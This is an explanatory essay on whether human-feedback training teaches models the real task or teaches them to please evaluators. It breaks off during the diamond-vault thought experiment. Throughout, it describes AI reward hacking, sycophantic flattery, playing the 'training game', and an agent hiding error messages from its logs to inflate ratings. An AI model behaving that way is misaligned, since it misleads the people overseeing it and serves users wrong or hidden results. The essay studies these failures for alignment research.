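# Whether models trained on human feedback learn the intended task or learn to look right to evaluators

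## What does human-feedback training reward, and what could a model learn from it?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue a document in almost any style but has no particular tendency to answer questions or follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to turn such a model into an assistant. People compare outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text summaries and later to instructions of every sort.

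Human-feedback training rewards outputs that people approve of, while developers want correct outputs. Approval and correctness coincide often enough for the method to be useful. But a model could earn approval either by doing the task or by producing whatever its judge will accept, and on many training examples both strategies lead to the same output.

### The pipeline

InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, shows how human-feedback training usually works. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. The team fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with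 a preferred and a rejected output. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people tend to prefer.

To get from choices to numbers one needs an assumption about how they relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which recent work such as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) still uses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the probability that a person prefers the first of two answers to the second:

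$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers, each a number $r(x,y)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards split the vote evenly. A lead of one point means that people choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model $r_\phi$ means choosing its weights $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, that is, to minimise

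$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

averaged over the recorded pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Only differences enter. Add 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt and the loss stays where it was, so the scale has no point above which an answer counts as correct. It orders answers by how people would choose between them.

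In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model against these scores. At this point researchers call the language model the policy, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

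Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and the first term is its average score on the answers $y$ that it writes to prompts $x$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second term penalizes drift from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which this stage began. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what people compared. It also preserves some variety in the answers.

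This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues set out:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy takes the starting probability of each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and one answer scores a point more than another, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. A wrong answer with a one-point lead gets the same boost as a right answer would, and the penalty restrains it only to the extent that the starting model was unlikely to write it.

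Training on human feedback has many variants. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. In its experiments, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward model to rankings produced by a language model instead of a person. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning works with any reward function, including "verifiable" rewards that are not learned from data, such as whether a program passes its tests. Here, "evaluator" means whatever does the judging in training: a person, a reward model or an automatic grader. Some automatic checks are complete, so any output they approve is correct, but a program can pass a handful of unit tests and still be wrong.

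### What an answer deserves and what it gets

Take a single answer. It has the score it deserves, the score that a person in a hurry gives it, and the score that the training signal gives it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, keep these apart as the oracle reward $R^*$, the human reward $R^{\text{human}}$ and the training reward $R^{\text{train}}$. Only experts without a time limit can usually establish $R^*$, which makes it too expensive to train on. A more common pair of names is true reward, for the score that an answer deserves by the standard developers care about, and proxy reward, for the score that training gives it. (The notation can mislead. Rafailov and colleagues also write $r^*$, but theirs is the hidden reward that would explain people's choices, mistakes included.)

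If a persuasive tone sways people, a reward model fitted to their choices will reward a persuasive tone, and it will add errors of its own. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6%. So a reward model can predict a labeller's choices about as well as a fellow labeller can. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the maximum accuracy of reward models in practice at 60 to 75%. But these figures all measure agreement, and a reward model that matched its labellers' every choice would also reproduce their mistakes.

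Part of the gap between what the InstructGPT data rewarded and what was intended came from how the labelling was set up, not from the labellers' human weaknesses. The labellers hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what the people who wrote them wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also had them put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Training on an imperfect proxy can still achieve much of what was intended. On tasks where the answer should come from the supplied text, the trained model invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

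Whether the gap has a pattern matters more than its size. An evaluator error is learnable if it follows a pattern that a model can pick up. No policy can exploit a labeller's random slips, because nothing in the prompt or the answer predicts them. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. Flattery is a form of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which a user told the model they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model warmly agreed.

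Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. A policy that hacks its reward may keep scoring well on new examples, and as Lambert stresses, the problem is then with the measure.

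### Two objectives that fit the same data

Suppose a developer trains a code assistant, and the reviewer who scores its programs runs only two simple tests on each. (Wen and colleagues trained a model on this kind of reward after finding that human reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.) The task is to write a function that returns the median of an odd-length list of numbers. The reviewer tries the list 1, 2, 3, expecting 2, and then a list containing only 5, expecting 5. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle entry passes both tests, but so does one that returns the middle entry without sorting. Given the list 9, 1, 4, the sorting program correctly returns 4, while the other returns 1. Because the reviewer never tries that list, both programs get full marks, and training reinforces whichever one the assistant wrote.

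A policy with the intended objective does the task as the developer meant it. If the task is to write code, it writes a program that works on every valid input, and if the task is to answer a question, it answers truthfully to the best of the model's knowledge. A policy with the approval objective produces whatever the evaluator will rate highly, right or wrong. For question-answering tasks, researchers variously call such a policy a "human simulator", an "instrumental policy" or an "evaluation simulator". A policy with the approval objective can still do good work. Sorting the list is a good way to pass two tests, so the policy might do it nearly every time. A correct program is therefore weak evidence of which objective produced it.

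A model's training loss is different from its learned objective. The loss, or in reinforcement learning the reward, determines how the algorithm updates the weights after each batch of answers. Each update makes better-scoring answers slightly more likely, but nothing in this procedure installs the score in the network as a goal. The learned objective is what the finished model's behaviour tracks when circumstances change. The fact that training maximised approval therefore does not by itself show that the model pursues approval.

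*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that selecting an agent for reward selects equally for pursuing anything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal happens to be the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, objected in the comments that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to select for that. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, added that under human feedback, what is rewarded nearly always differs slightly from any sensible version of the task, and a model that thinks about the rater can nearly always use those differences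 to get more reward.

The objection weakens Turner's prediction that trained agents will not mainly value reward, which seems most secure when reward and task coincide perfectly. Turner also wrote that he had not yet analysed what changes when the agent starts as a pretrained language model. His logical point still holds, because the fact that a score drove the updates does not show that the model pursues the score. Nor does it show that the model pursues the task, even if the scoring was flawless. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a model that behaved well in training competently pursues the wrong goal on new inputs.

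When several solutions fit the training data equally well, which one a model learns depends on the inductive bias of the learning process, meaning its tendency to find some solutions rather than others. So whether human-feedback training produces models that do the task depends on this bias as well as on how well people judge. This leaves open whether training can reliably produce the intended objective when the loss does not single it out.

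### Three grades of claim

"The model is gaming its reward" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is exploitation, meaning that the policy gets a high score through a flaw in the scoring. Examples include the program that skips the sorting and a well-known boat-racing agent that circled to hit targets for points and never finished the race. This claim doesn't assume that the agent had any concept of a judge. It only requires evidence that the proxy reward went up and the true reward did not.

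A stronger claim is that the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the evaluator. Suppose the code assistant starts sorting only once it believes that the reviewer has begun testing unsorted lists. The user wanted a median all along, so an assistant with the intended objective would have sorted whatever it believed about the reviewer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model does not count as reward-seeking just because it scores highly. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs, since a model might reason about graders in coding tasks and not in ordinary conversation. Awareness of being judged comes in degrees, so there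 is no sharp border between reward-seeking and plain exploitation. A reviewer's preferences are also evidence of what users want, so a model that follows them may simply be trying to serve the user. A convincing test therefore needs cases where the reviewer's preferences conflict with what the user wants.

The strongest claim is about why the model follows the evaluator. The model may seek approval for its own sake. If so, it should meet Turner's criterion for a "reward optimizer" and reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Or it may seek approval as a means to something else, such as getting through training without being modified. Both motives look the same while an evaluator is watching, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that does not separate them. Evidence that a model's behaviour depends on its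 beliefs about the evaluator therefore does not establish either motive.

These differences affect how a developer could respond. Adding a third test, on an unsorted list, removes the reward for skipping the sort. An assistant that writes code to satisfy the reviewer will learn about the third test and pass it too, but its objective will stay the same. An assistant that passes tests only to avoid modification has no reason to keep writing correct code once nobody can modify it.

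## Does the training loss favour answers that are right or answers that look right?

A policy that answers truthfully and one that seeks approval get the same score when the evaluator judges correctly. When the evaluator is wrong, the training loss favours the answer that looks right if the model can predict the mistake, and favours neither policy if the mistake is random.

People who accept this can still disagree about how often evaluators make predictable mistakes, and about how a model will answer new questions after developers have removed the mistakes they could find.

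### When a false answer scores higher

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) imagines a company that trains a single, very capable model using what she calls human feedback on diverse tasks. The model first learns to predict text, video and other data, and then to imitate people working at a computer. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from mathematics puzzles to business advice, with rewards based on human judgement and on measures such as game scores. The company takes only basic safety precautions. Its evaluators penalise lying and harmful behaviour when they notice it, and its researchers test for the bad behaviour they can think of. Cotra assumes this to work out what would happen if companies did no more, and does not claim that real companies would stop there.

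Cotra argues that by the end of training, such a model would have a high degree of situational awareness, meaning it would understand that it is a model in training and know a good deal about the people who judge it. It would learn much of this from human feedback, which carries information about what people look for and what they overlook. She compares the model to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking of essays.

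Evaluators sometimes hold false beliefs that the model could correct. Cotra gives the example of a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would probably have earned more reward by hiding its discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun than by reporting it. She expects modern evaluators to have similar blind spots. A model can also give evaluators a false impression of itself, for instance by seeming more hard-working or closer to their politics than it is. And it can do harm that people tend to underrate. For example, a model that runs a supply chain might improve daily efficiency, which everyone notices, by giving up protection against rare but very costly shortages.

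Not all of these opportunities make the loss favour false answers. Cotra likens flattery to a barista being charming to earn tips, but a charming barista can still make the coffee properly. If evaluators like a warm tone, the highest-scoring answer may well be a correct one in a warm tone. The loss then distorts the style but still favours the right content. The Church's case is worse because no wording of the true answer would score as well as the false one.

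Cotra describes a model as "playing the training game" if it makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the developers, including on safety tests, and knowingly disregards what they want whenever doing so earns more reward. This is a form of reward-seeking, and the definition also does not specify the model's motive.

On this argument, simple precautions change how a model can exploit its training but don't remove the incentive to do so. If the company hires more thoughtful evaluators, the model gains by exploiting whatever they still miss. If it sets traps, the model gains by working out which situations are likely to be traps. An honest model can never earn more reward than one that plays the training game, because the second model can also behave honestly wherever honesty earns the most. The two can tie only if training contains no situation in which the model could see that dishonesty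 would earn more.

Cotra's essay contains examples and reasoning, but no experiment and no estimate of how common such situations are. She also argues that a model of this kind, once widely deployed, would probably try to seize control. That argument needs further premises about how capable the model is and how much control people give up, but the claim about scores does not. Even if one strategy would score higher, training might not find it. Some people have suggested to Cotra that training might favour honesty because it is an especially simple strategy, even if it received somewhat less reward, but she was not persuaded.

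### A count of 1,000 questions

Suppose a model can accurately predict both the true answer to each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the answer the evaluator believes. It earns a point whenever its answer matches the evaluator's. The evaluator is right about 950 and wrong about the other 50, which all concern a popular misconception.

A truthful policy earns 950 points, while a policy that answers by simulating what the evaluator would approve earns all 1,000. The second policy gives the true answer 950 times, and its 50-point lead comes entirely from the other 50 answers, which are false.

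Now suppose instead that the evaluator knows every answer, but a fault in the recording software flips each label with a probability of 5%. Whatever the question, the true answer has a 95% chance of matching the label and the false one a 5% chance. The best prediction of the label is therefore the truth, and a policy that is after approval will give it. Both policies expect 950 points. In any one run the total will typically land within about seven points of that, but the two policies will share the same luck because they give the same answers. (A model that saw the same 1,000 questions many times could memorise the flipped labels and get full marks. That would be ordinary overfitting.)

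A model can learn to exploit an evaluator's errors without knowing exactly which questions they fall on. If the evaluator is wrong about 40% of medical questions, and nothing in a question indicates which ones, true answers still score better, with an expected 60 points per hundred questions against 40 for false ones. If the evaluator is wrong about 60% of them, false answers score better. With two possible answers, truth loses only where the model can pick out a group of questions on which the evaluator is wrong more often than right. The evaluator's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether such groups exist. At a 5% error rate, a truthful policy does as well as one that predicts the evaluator's judgements if the errors are unpredictable. If the model can predict all of them, the truthful policy scores 50 points less per thousand questions.

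The advantage of simulating approval also grows as models get better at predicting evaluators. A weaker model might spot 40 of the evaluator's 50 mistakes but wrongly expect a mistake on 45 other questions. If it answers as it thinks the evaluator would, it gains 40 points and loses 45, finishing on 945, which is 5 points lower than if it had told the truth. Good behaviour in a weak model is therefore poor evidence about a strong one trained on the same feedback.

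Finally, suppose the developer tries to remove the bad questions. If the developer removes all 50, both policies score 950 out of 950, so the score doesn't distinguish them. If ten remain, the approval policy still leads by ten points.

| Training feedback | Truthful policy | Approval policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator predictably wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions | 950 | 1,000 |
| 5% of the 1,000 labels flipped at random | 950 expected | 950 expected |
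| 40 of the 50 bad questions removed | 950 of 960 | 960 of 960 |
| All 50 bad questions removed | 950 of 950 | 950 of 950 |

Two policies that tie in training can perform differently on new questions. Suppose both answer 1,000 new, harder questions, on which the evaluator is predictably wrong 30% of the time. If the model still knows all the answers, the truthful policy gets all 1,000 right and the approval policy gets 700 right. But the same evaluator would mark all 1,000 of the approval policy's answers as correct and only 700 of the truthful policy's, so a developer who relied on those marks would choose the worse policy.

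Clean data therefore stops the loss from favouring false answers but doesn't make it favour the intended objective. The count doesn't show which of the two tied policies a real model would learn. It also assumes that the model knows every true answer. If the model can be mistaken, we have to distinguish telling the truth from saying what it believes.

### Two theorems about honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this separation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and prove general versions of the first and last rows of the table. They study how developers can train a capable AI system to report what it believes, even about matters the developers cannot check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out this problem in 2021. A fact is latent for someone who cannot observe it directly, and the facts that matter here are those latent for the developers.

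The proofs use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of causes and effects with special nodes for decisions and rewards. For an AI weather reporter, the temperature, rainfall and wind readings are chance nodes, and arrows run from them to the reporter's decision node because it sees them before it answers. Sunshine is another chance node. It influences the readings, but neither the reporter nor the developers can see it. Developers cannot base a reward on something they don't observe, so no arrow can run from sunshine to the reward node. They can only reward answers that match their own best guess about the sunshine.

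A change of circumstances, or distributional shift, replaces the probabilities at one or more of the diagram's nodes, as when the reports start to come from hotter countries or a wind gauge jams and always reads zero. In this framework, an agent is a rule that supplies a policy for every such shift, and it is robustly capable if that policy is always the best one available. A robustly capable reporter whose reward depends on the real weather will stop relying on the jammed gauge and estimate the wind from the other readings.

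An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. Formally, the answer $y$ to a question about the variable $Y$ is honest if, for every other possible value $\hat{y}$,

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \;\geq\; \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D)$$

where $\mathcal{M}^A$ is the agent's own model of the world and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what it observes before deciding. A football referee who follows an accurate linesman's one mistaken call is honest and wrong. With enough information and a good enough model of the world, the gap closes, and an agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones. Even short of that point, a grader who was never wrong would make honesty the best policy, because an agent's best guess is its best chance of a point.

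Real graders can be wrong, so Friedl and colleagues add a node $E$ for the answer that the evaluator believes to be correct. The agent gets a point when its answer matches $E$. They call an agent that always answers this way an evaluation simulator. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake about $Y$ if

$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E=y \mid Q, \mathbf{Pa}^D) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y \mid Q, \mathbf{Pa}^D)$$

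that is, if, given the question $Q$ and everything else the agent can see, the answer the evaluator most probably favours differs from the one that is most probably true. For yes-or-no questions this is the threshold from the count, where the evaluator is wrong more often than right.

According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. The proof is that matching the evaluator scores highest and a robustly capable agent does whatever scores highest, so it repeats the evaluator's mistakes. An agent that capable must also have an accurate model of the world, so it does not believe the wrong answers it gives.

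A policy counts as honest here only if all its answers are honest, so one evaluator mistake that the policy can learn is enough to make the best policy dishonest. The approval policy in the count is dishonest by this definition, although 95% of its training answers are true. Theorem 5.1 shows what the best-scoring policy does on questions the evaluator gets wrong, but not how many such questions there are.

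Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes on the training data but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training data, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. For example, suppose a model learns to label computer programs as correct or faulty from an engineer's judgements, all of them accurate. One possible agent predicts whether the program works, and another predicts what the engineer would conclude. Both get the maximum reward in training, but they give different labels to a program whose fault is too subtle for the engineer to find. To show this in general, the proof defines one reward for true answers and another for matching the evaluator. It shows that the same policies are best under both on the training data, then considers a case where the evaluator errs.

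One way to try to avoid this problem is to reward honesty, as economists do. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to them. That incentive requires the auctioneer to hand over the object every time. A deployed model normally gets no reward for each honest answer, so, as Friedl and colleagues point out, training has to produce honesty that lasts after the rewards stop.

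### What the theorems assume

Theorem 5.2 shows that an indifferent strategy may produce the evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. The same method would show that an indifferent strategy may produce an agent that tells the truth until 2050 and lies from then on, because that agent also fits any training data collected before 2050. Few people worry about such an agent, because it seems an unnatural thing to learn. Friedl and colleagues call the evaluation simulator a natural way for an agent to generalise, which is plausible, but the proof neither depends on this claim nor supports it.

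The proof relies mainly on an assumption of indifference. A strategy is defined as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. If training could output any agent with a perfect training record, the proof only has to show that the simulator has one. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, claiming that no strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But a learning process that depends only on behaviour can still have a strong tendency to find one of two equally good solutions. If that tendency favoured honesty, and developers had good grounds to believe it did, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

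Theorem 5.1 assumes that the agent is optimal, but it doesn't assume indifference, because the simulator scores strictly higher in that setting. A truthful policy in the first row of the table falls only 5% short of the maximum, so a model that ends training below a perfect score might still be truthful. Critics of Cotra's argument doubt that training reliably finds the highest-scoring policy. The full definition of robust capability is even stricter, requiring the best policy under every possible shift, which no existing model achieves. Assuming optimality is reasonable for working out which behaviour training incentivises, but it is a much weaker guide to what a particular model has learned.

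The theorems also assume that the agent and the world share a single set of variables, and that questions refer to them unambiguously. That may be harmless for a question about rainfall. But suppose someone asks a modern chemist how much phlogiston a log contains. Eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off phlogiston, but nothing in a modern chemist's picture of the world corresponds to it, so there is no amount that the chemist finds most probable. Some human questions might likewise use concepts that correspond to nothing in a very capable model's picture of the world. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it hard even to define an honest answer. Dropping the assumption would therefore make the problem harder.

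Theorem 5.1 is also restricted to cases in which the agent's answer affects nothing except its own reward. In the proof, the evaluator forms a view and then checks whether the agent's answer agrees with it, so the agent can exploit mistakes the evaluator would have made anyway but cannot cause new ones. The theorem therefore does not cover persuasive answers that change the evaluator's mind, or the efforts to manage impressions that Cotra describes.

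### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators can make predictable errors without being prejudiced or careless. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who know exactly what they want but see only part of what the model did. Someone who asks an AI agent to install software, for example, may read a log of the results and never inspect the machine. The person forms a belief about what probably happened, estimates how good that was, and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model applied to those estimates. The reward model is then fitted as if the person had seen everything.

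Let $G$ be the true total reward for a course of events, and let $G_{\text{obs}}$ be the total that the person expects after seeing the log. Let $J(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be their averages under a policy $\pi$. Developers want the policy with the highest $J$, but RLHF selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$ if it has unlimited comparisons and the same events always produce the same log.

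The person can overestimate a course of events or underestimate it. Let $\bar{E}^+$ be the average overestimate under a policy, counting zero where there is none, and $\bar{E}^-$ the average underestimate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

Suppose that RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy does not look best. The selected policy then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best one, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for it. This difference equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so the selected policy must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues, who prove this result, call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification.

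In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the truly best one partly because people overestimate it more. In overjustification, the policy makes people underestimate it less, but does worse work as a result. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which keeps the supervisor well informed but leaves no time to plan the next step.

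In their simplest example, an agent must install a graphics card driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on such cards. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and a working CUDA installation earns another 10. A failed attempt at installing CUDA loses 5 points if the log shows the error, and 6 if the agent has added a command that discards error messages, because the person dislikes hidden failures. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time.

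If the agent logs errors, it averages $1 + 0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 5 = 3.5$ points. If it discards them, it averages 3. If it stops after the driver, it gets 1. So the best policy is to attempt the installation and log any error.

The person, however, sees only the log. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver, as it would if the agent had stopped there. The person has to guess whether the agent stopped, which is worth 1 point, or hid a failure, which is worth −5. If both seem equally likely, the log looks worth −2. A visible failure looks worth −4, which is its true value. Discarding the error message therefore raises the apparent value from −4 to −2 while lowering the true value from −4 to −5.

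| Policy | True average | Average as it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt CUDA, discard errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF selects the policy that discards errors, which is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5 points. To prevent this, the person would have to be more than five-sixths sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA hides a failure. In general, if hiding a failure loses $r$ points on top of the usual 5, the agent learns to hide failures whenever the person's suspicion is below $5/(5+r)$. When $r$ is 5, the person needs to be only half sure. Strongly disliking concealment therefore gives the person some protection, but only if they also suspect that failures are being hidden.

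More suspicion can also backfire. Suppose the original penalties apply, but the installation works only one time in ten and the person is 90% sure that a log without CUDA hides a failure. The agent should now stop after the driver, which earns 1 point. But the person would value the resulting log at −4.4. They would value an attempt at −2.5 on average if errors are logged, which is its true average, and at about −2.9 if errors are discarded. RLHF therefore selects the attempt with errors logged. The agent tries an installation that fails nine times in ten only to show that it isn't hiding a failure, which is called overjustification. With less suspicion, it would have learned to hide its failures, and at these odds no level of suspicion would have taught it to stop.

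The agent in the example doesn't need to understand the person. It has a few actions to choose from and a score for each, and the score is higher when errors disappear from the log. In the terms used earlier, this is exploitation, not reward-seeking. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive because the policy systematically produces false beliefs in a way that raises its score, and their formal definition does not require intent.

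They also ran the example with a simulated person, fitting a reward model to the person's choices and computing the best policy under it. The best policy switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where the formula predicts. This checks the algebra in a world of seven states but doesn't measure how often real evaluators reward concealment. Concealment is also rewarded only while the person has wrong expectations about how the agent behaves. Someone who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences would give accurate feedback on average without looking at the log. In the first case, such a person would know that an agent which always attempts the installation never stops after the driver, and would read the silent log correctly.

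Another approach is instead to leave the person's view limited and correct for it by fitting the reward model to what the person believed at the time. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen badly. The corrected version found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those to luck. In the fourth, the case in the table, it still learned to discard errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so we can infer only an average value for the two kinds of success from the person's choices. Those choices fit a reward function that puts a very high value on succeeding while discarding errors, and under that function discarding errors is the best policy.

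## Can the learning process favour the intended objective when the loss does not?

When a truthful policy and an approval-seeking one have the same training loss, many machine learning researchers expect inductive bias to favour the truthful one. In 2021 Paul Christiano explained why people expect this and why he feared they were wrong.

He considered what he called the naive training strategy. A developer trains an AI system both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about what is going on, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the developer's account. The developer trains the question-answering only on questions that people can answer reliably, and hopes that the system will be equally honest about the rest. For example, if the system bought shares because it expects a merger, it should say so when asked.

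The optimistic view is that "answer as well as you can" is an easier rule to learn than "predict what people would answer". A system following the second rule has to work out what is true, then what a person would notice and conclude, and then give that conclusion as its answer. The extra steps change nothing on questions that people get right, so a learning process that favours simple rules should leave them out.

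Christiano called the honest policy the intended policy and the alternative the instrumental policy, because the alternative answers well only as a means to a low loss. He worried that predicting people is also a natural thing to learn, especially if the system's job already requires it. A system that trades for profit, for example, has to predict other traders. He had the impression that a large share of the optimists about alignment were counting on the intended policy, while many alignment researchers doubted the whole project. He disagreed with the doubters mainly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

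### What an honest answer costs

One way to measure simplicity is to count the bits needed to specify a model. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a model's probability before any training. In Christiano's illustration, a model's picture of the world takes a trillion bits, and both policies need all of it. To predict a person's answer, the model only has to find where in that picture the person writes the answer down, which might take another 1,000 bits. To answer honestly, it needs rules for translating its concepts into ordinary language, which might take another 10,000.

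The difference of 9,000 bits is less than a hundred-millionth of the total, but a strict simplicity prior would favour the predictor by a factor of $2^{9000}$. "Answer as well as you can" is short in English because the reader already knows what the words mean, but a network has to store that knowledge.

The learning process may already favour the intended objective. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post that grew out of work with Christiano, compares two models that share a picture of the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. The honest model translates the question into a statement in its internal language and looks up whether the statement is true. The other treats the question as a string of characters and looks up what a person would say in response. The post's answer to whether the honest model can make up for its extra complexity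 is "very plausibly yes", because a picture of the world that includes people must include much about how they use language, and the honest model can reuse that knowledge.

There are exceptions. If the network represents people as collections of neurons, it can't easily extract the meaning of their words from that representation. If it represents how people reason in language, including their biases, the simplest way to reuse that information copies the biases too, and the model meant to be honest repeats human mistakes. So the comparison depends on how a network represents people, and we can't settle it by reasoning about simplicity in general.

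Christiano also proposed a way to make the honest model as simple to specify as the predictor. The network would have both an honest output and a predicting output, and training would require them to agree on a set of reliable questions. Very few possible models of a human use language correctly, so this requirement determines much of the network's model of people. In the example, the two outputs take 11,000 bits to specify and the requirement saves 10,000, which leaves the same total as for the predictor alone. Training would then need a further step to favour honesty, such as adding questions on which more careful labelling had caught ordinary labellers' mistakes.

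The post lists several ways this could fail. A revised version required the outputs to agree on every possible input except where the person would not understand the question. But a network can meet that condition by modelling a person who understands nothing. The condition then rules out almost nothing and saves hardly any bits, which the post describes as a basically fatal flaw in the revised version.

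A system might also copy human errors even if its job never required it to predict people. If its concepts are very different from ours, it could answer a question by predicting what a camera would show and then inferring which state of the world, in human terms, best explains the footage. This could be simpler than translating directly between the two sets of concepts, and it works as long as nobody tampers with the camera.

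### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, built a thought experiment around such a camera. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose footage people rate most highly. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it.

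To predict that footage correctly, the system's predictor must represent the tampering in some form. So the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on cases where a weak AI system operates the vault and people can tell exactly what happened.

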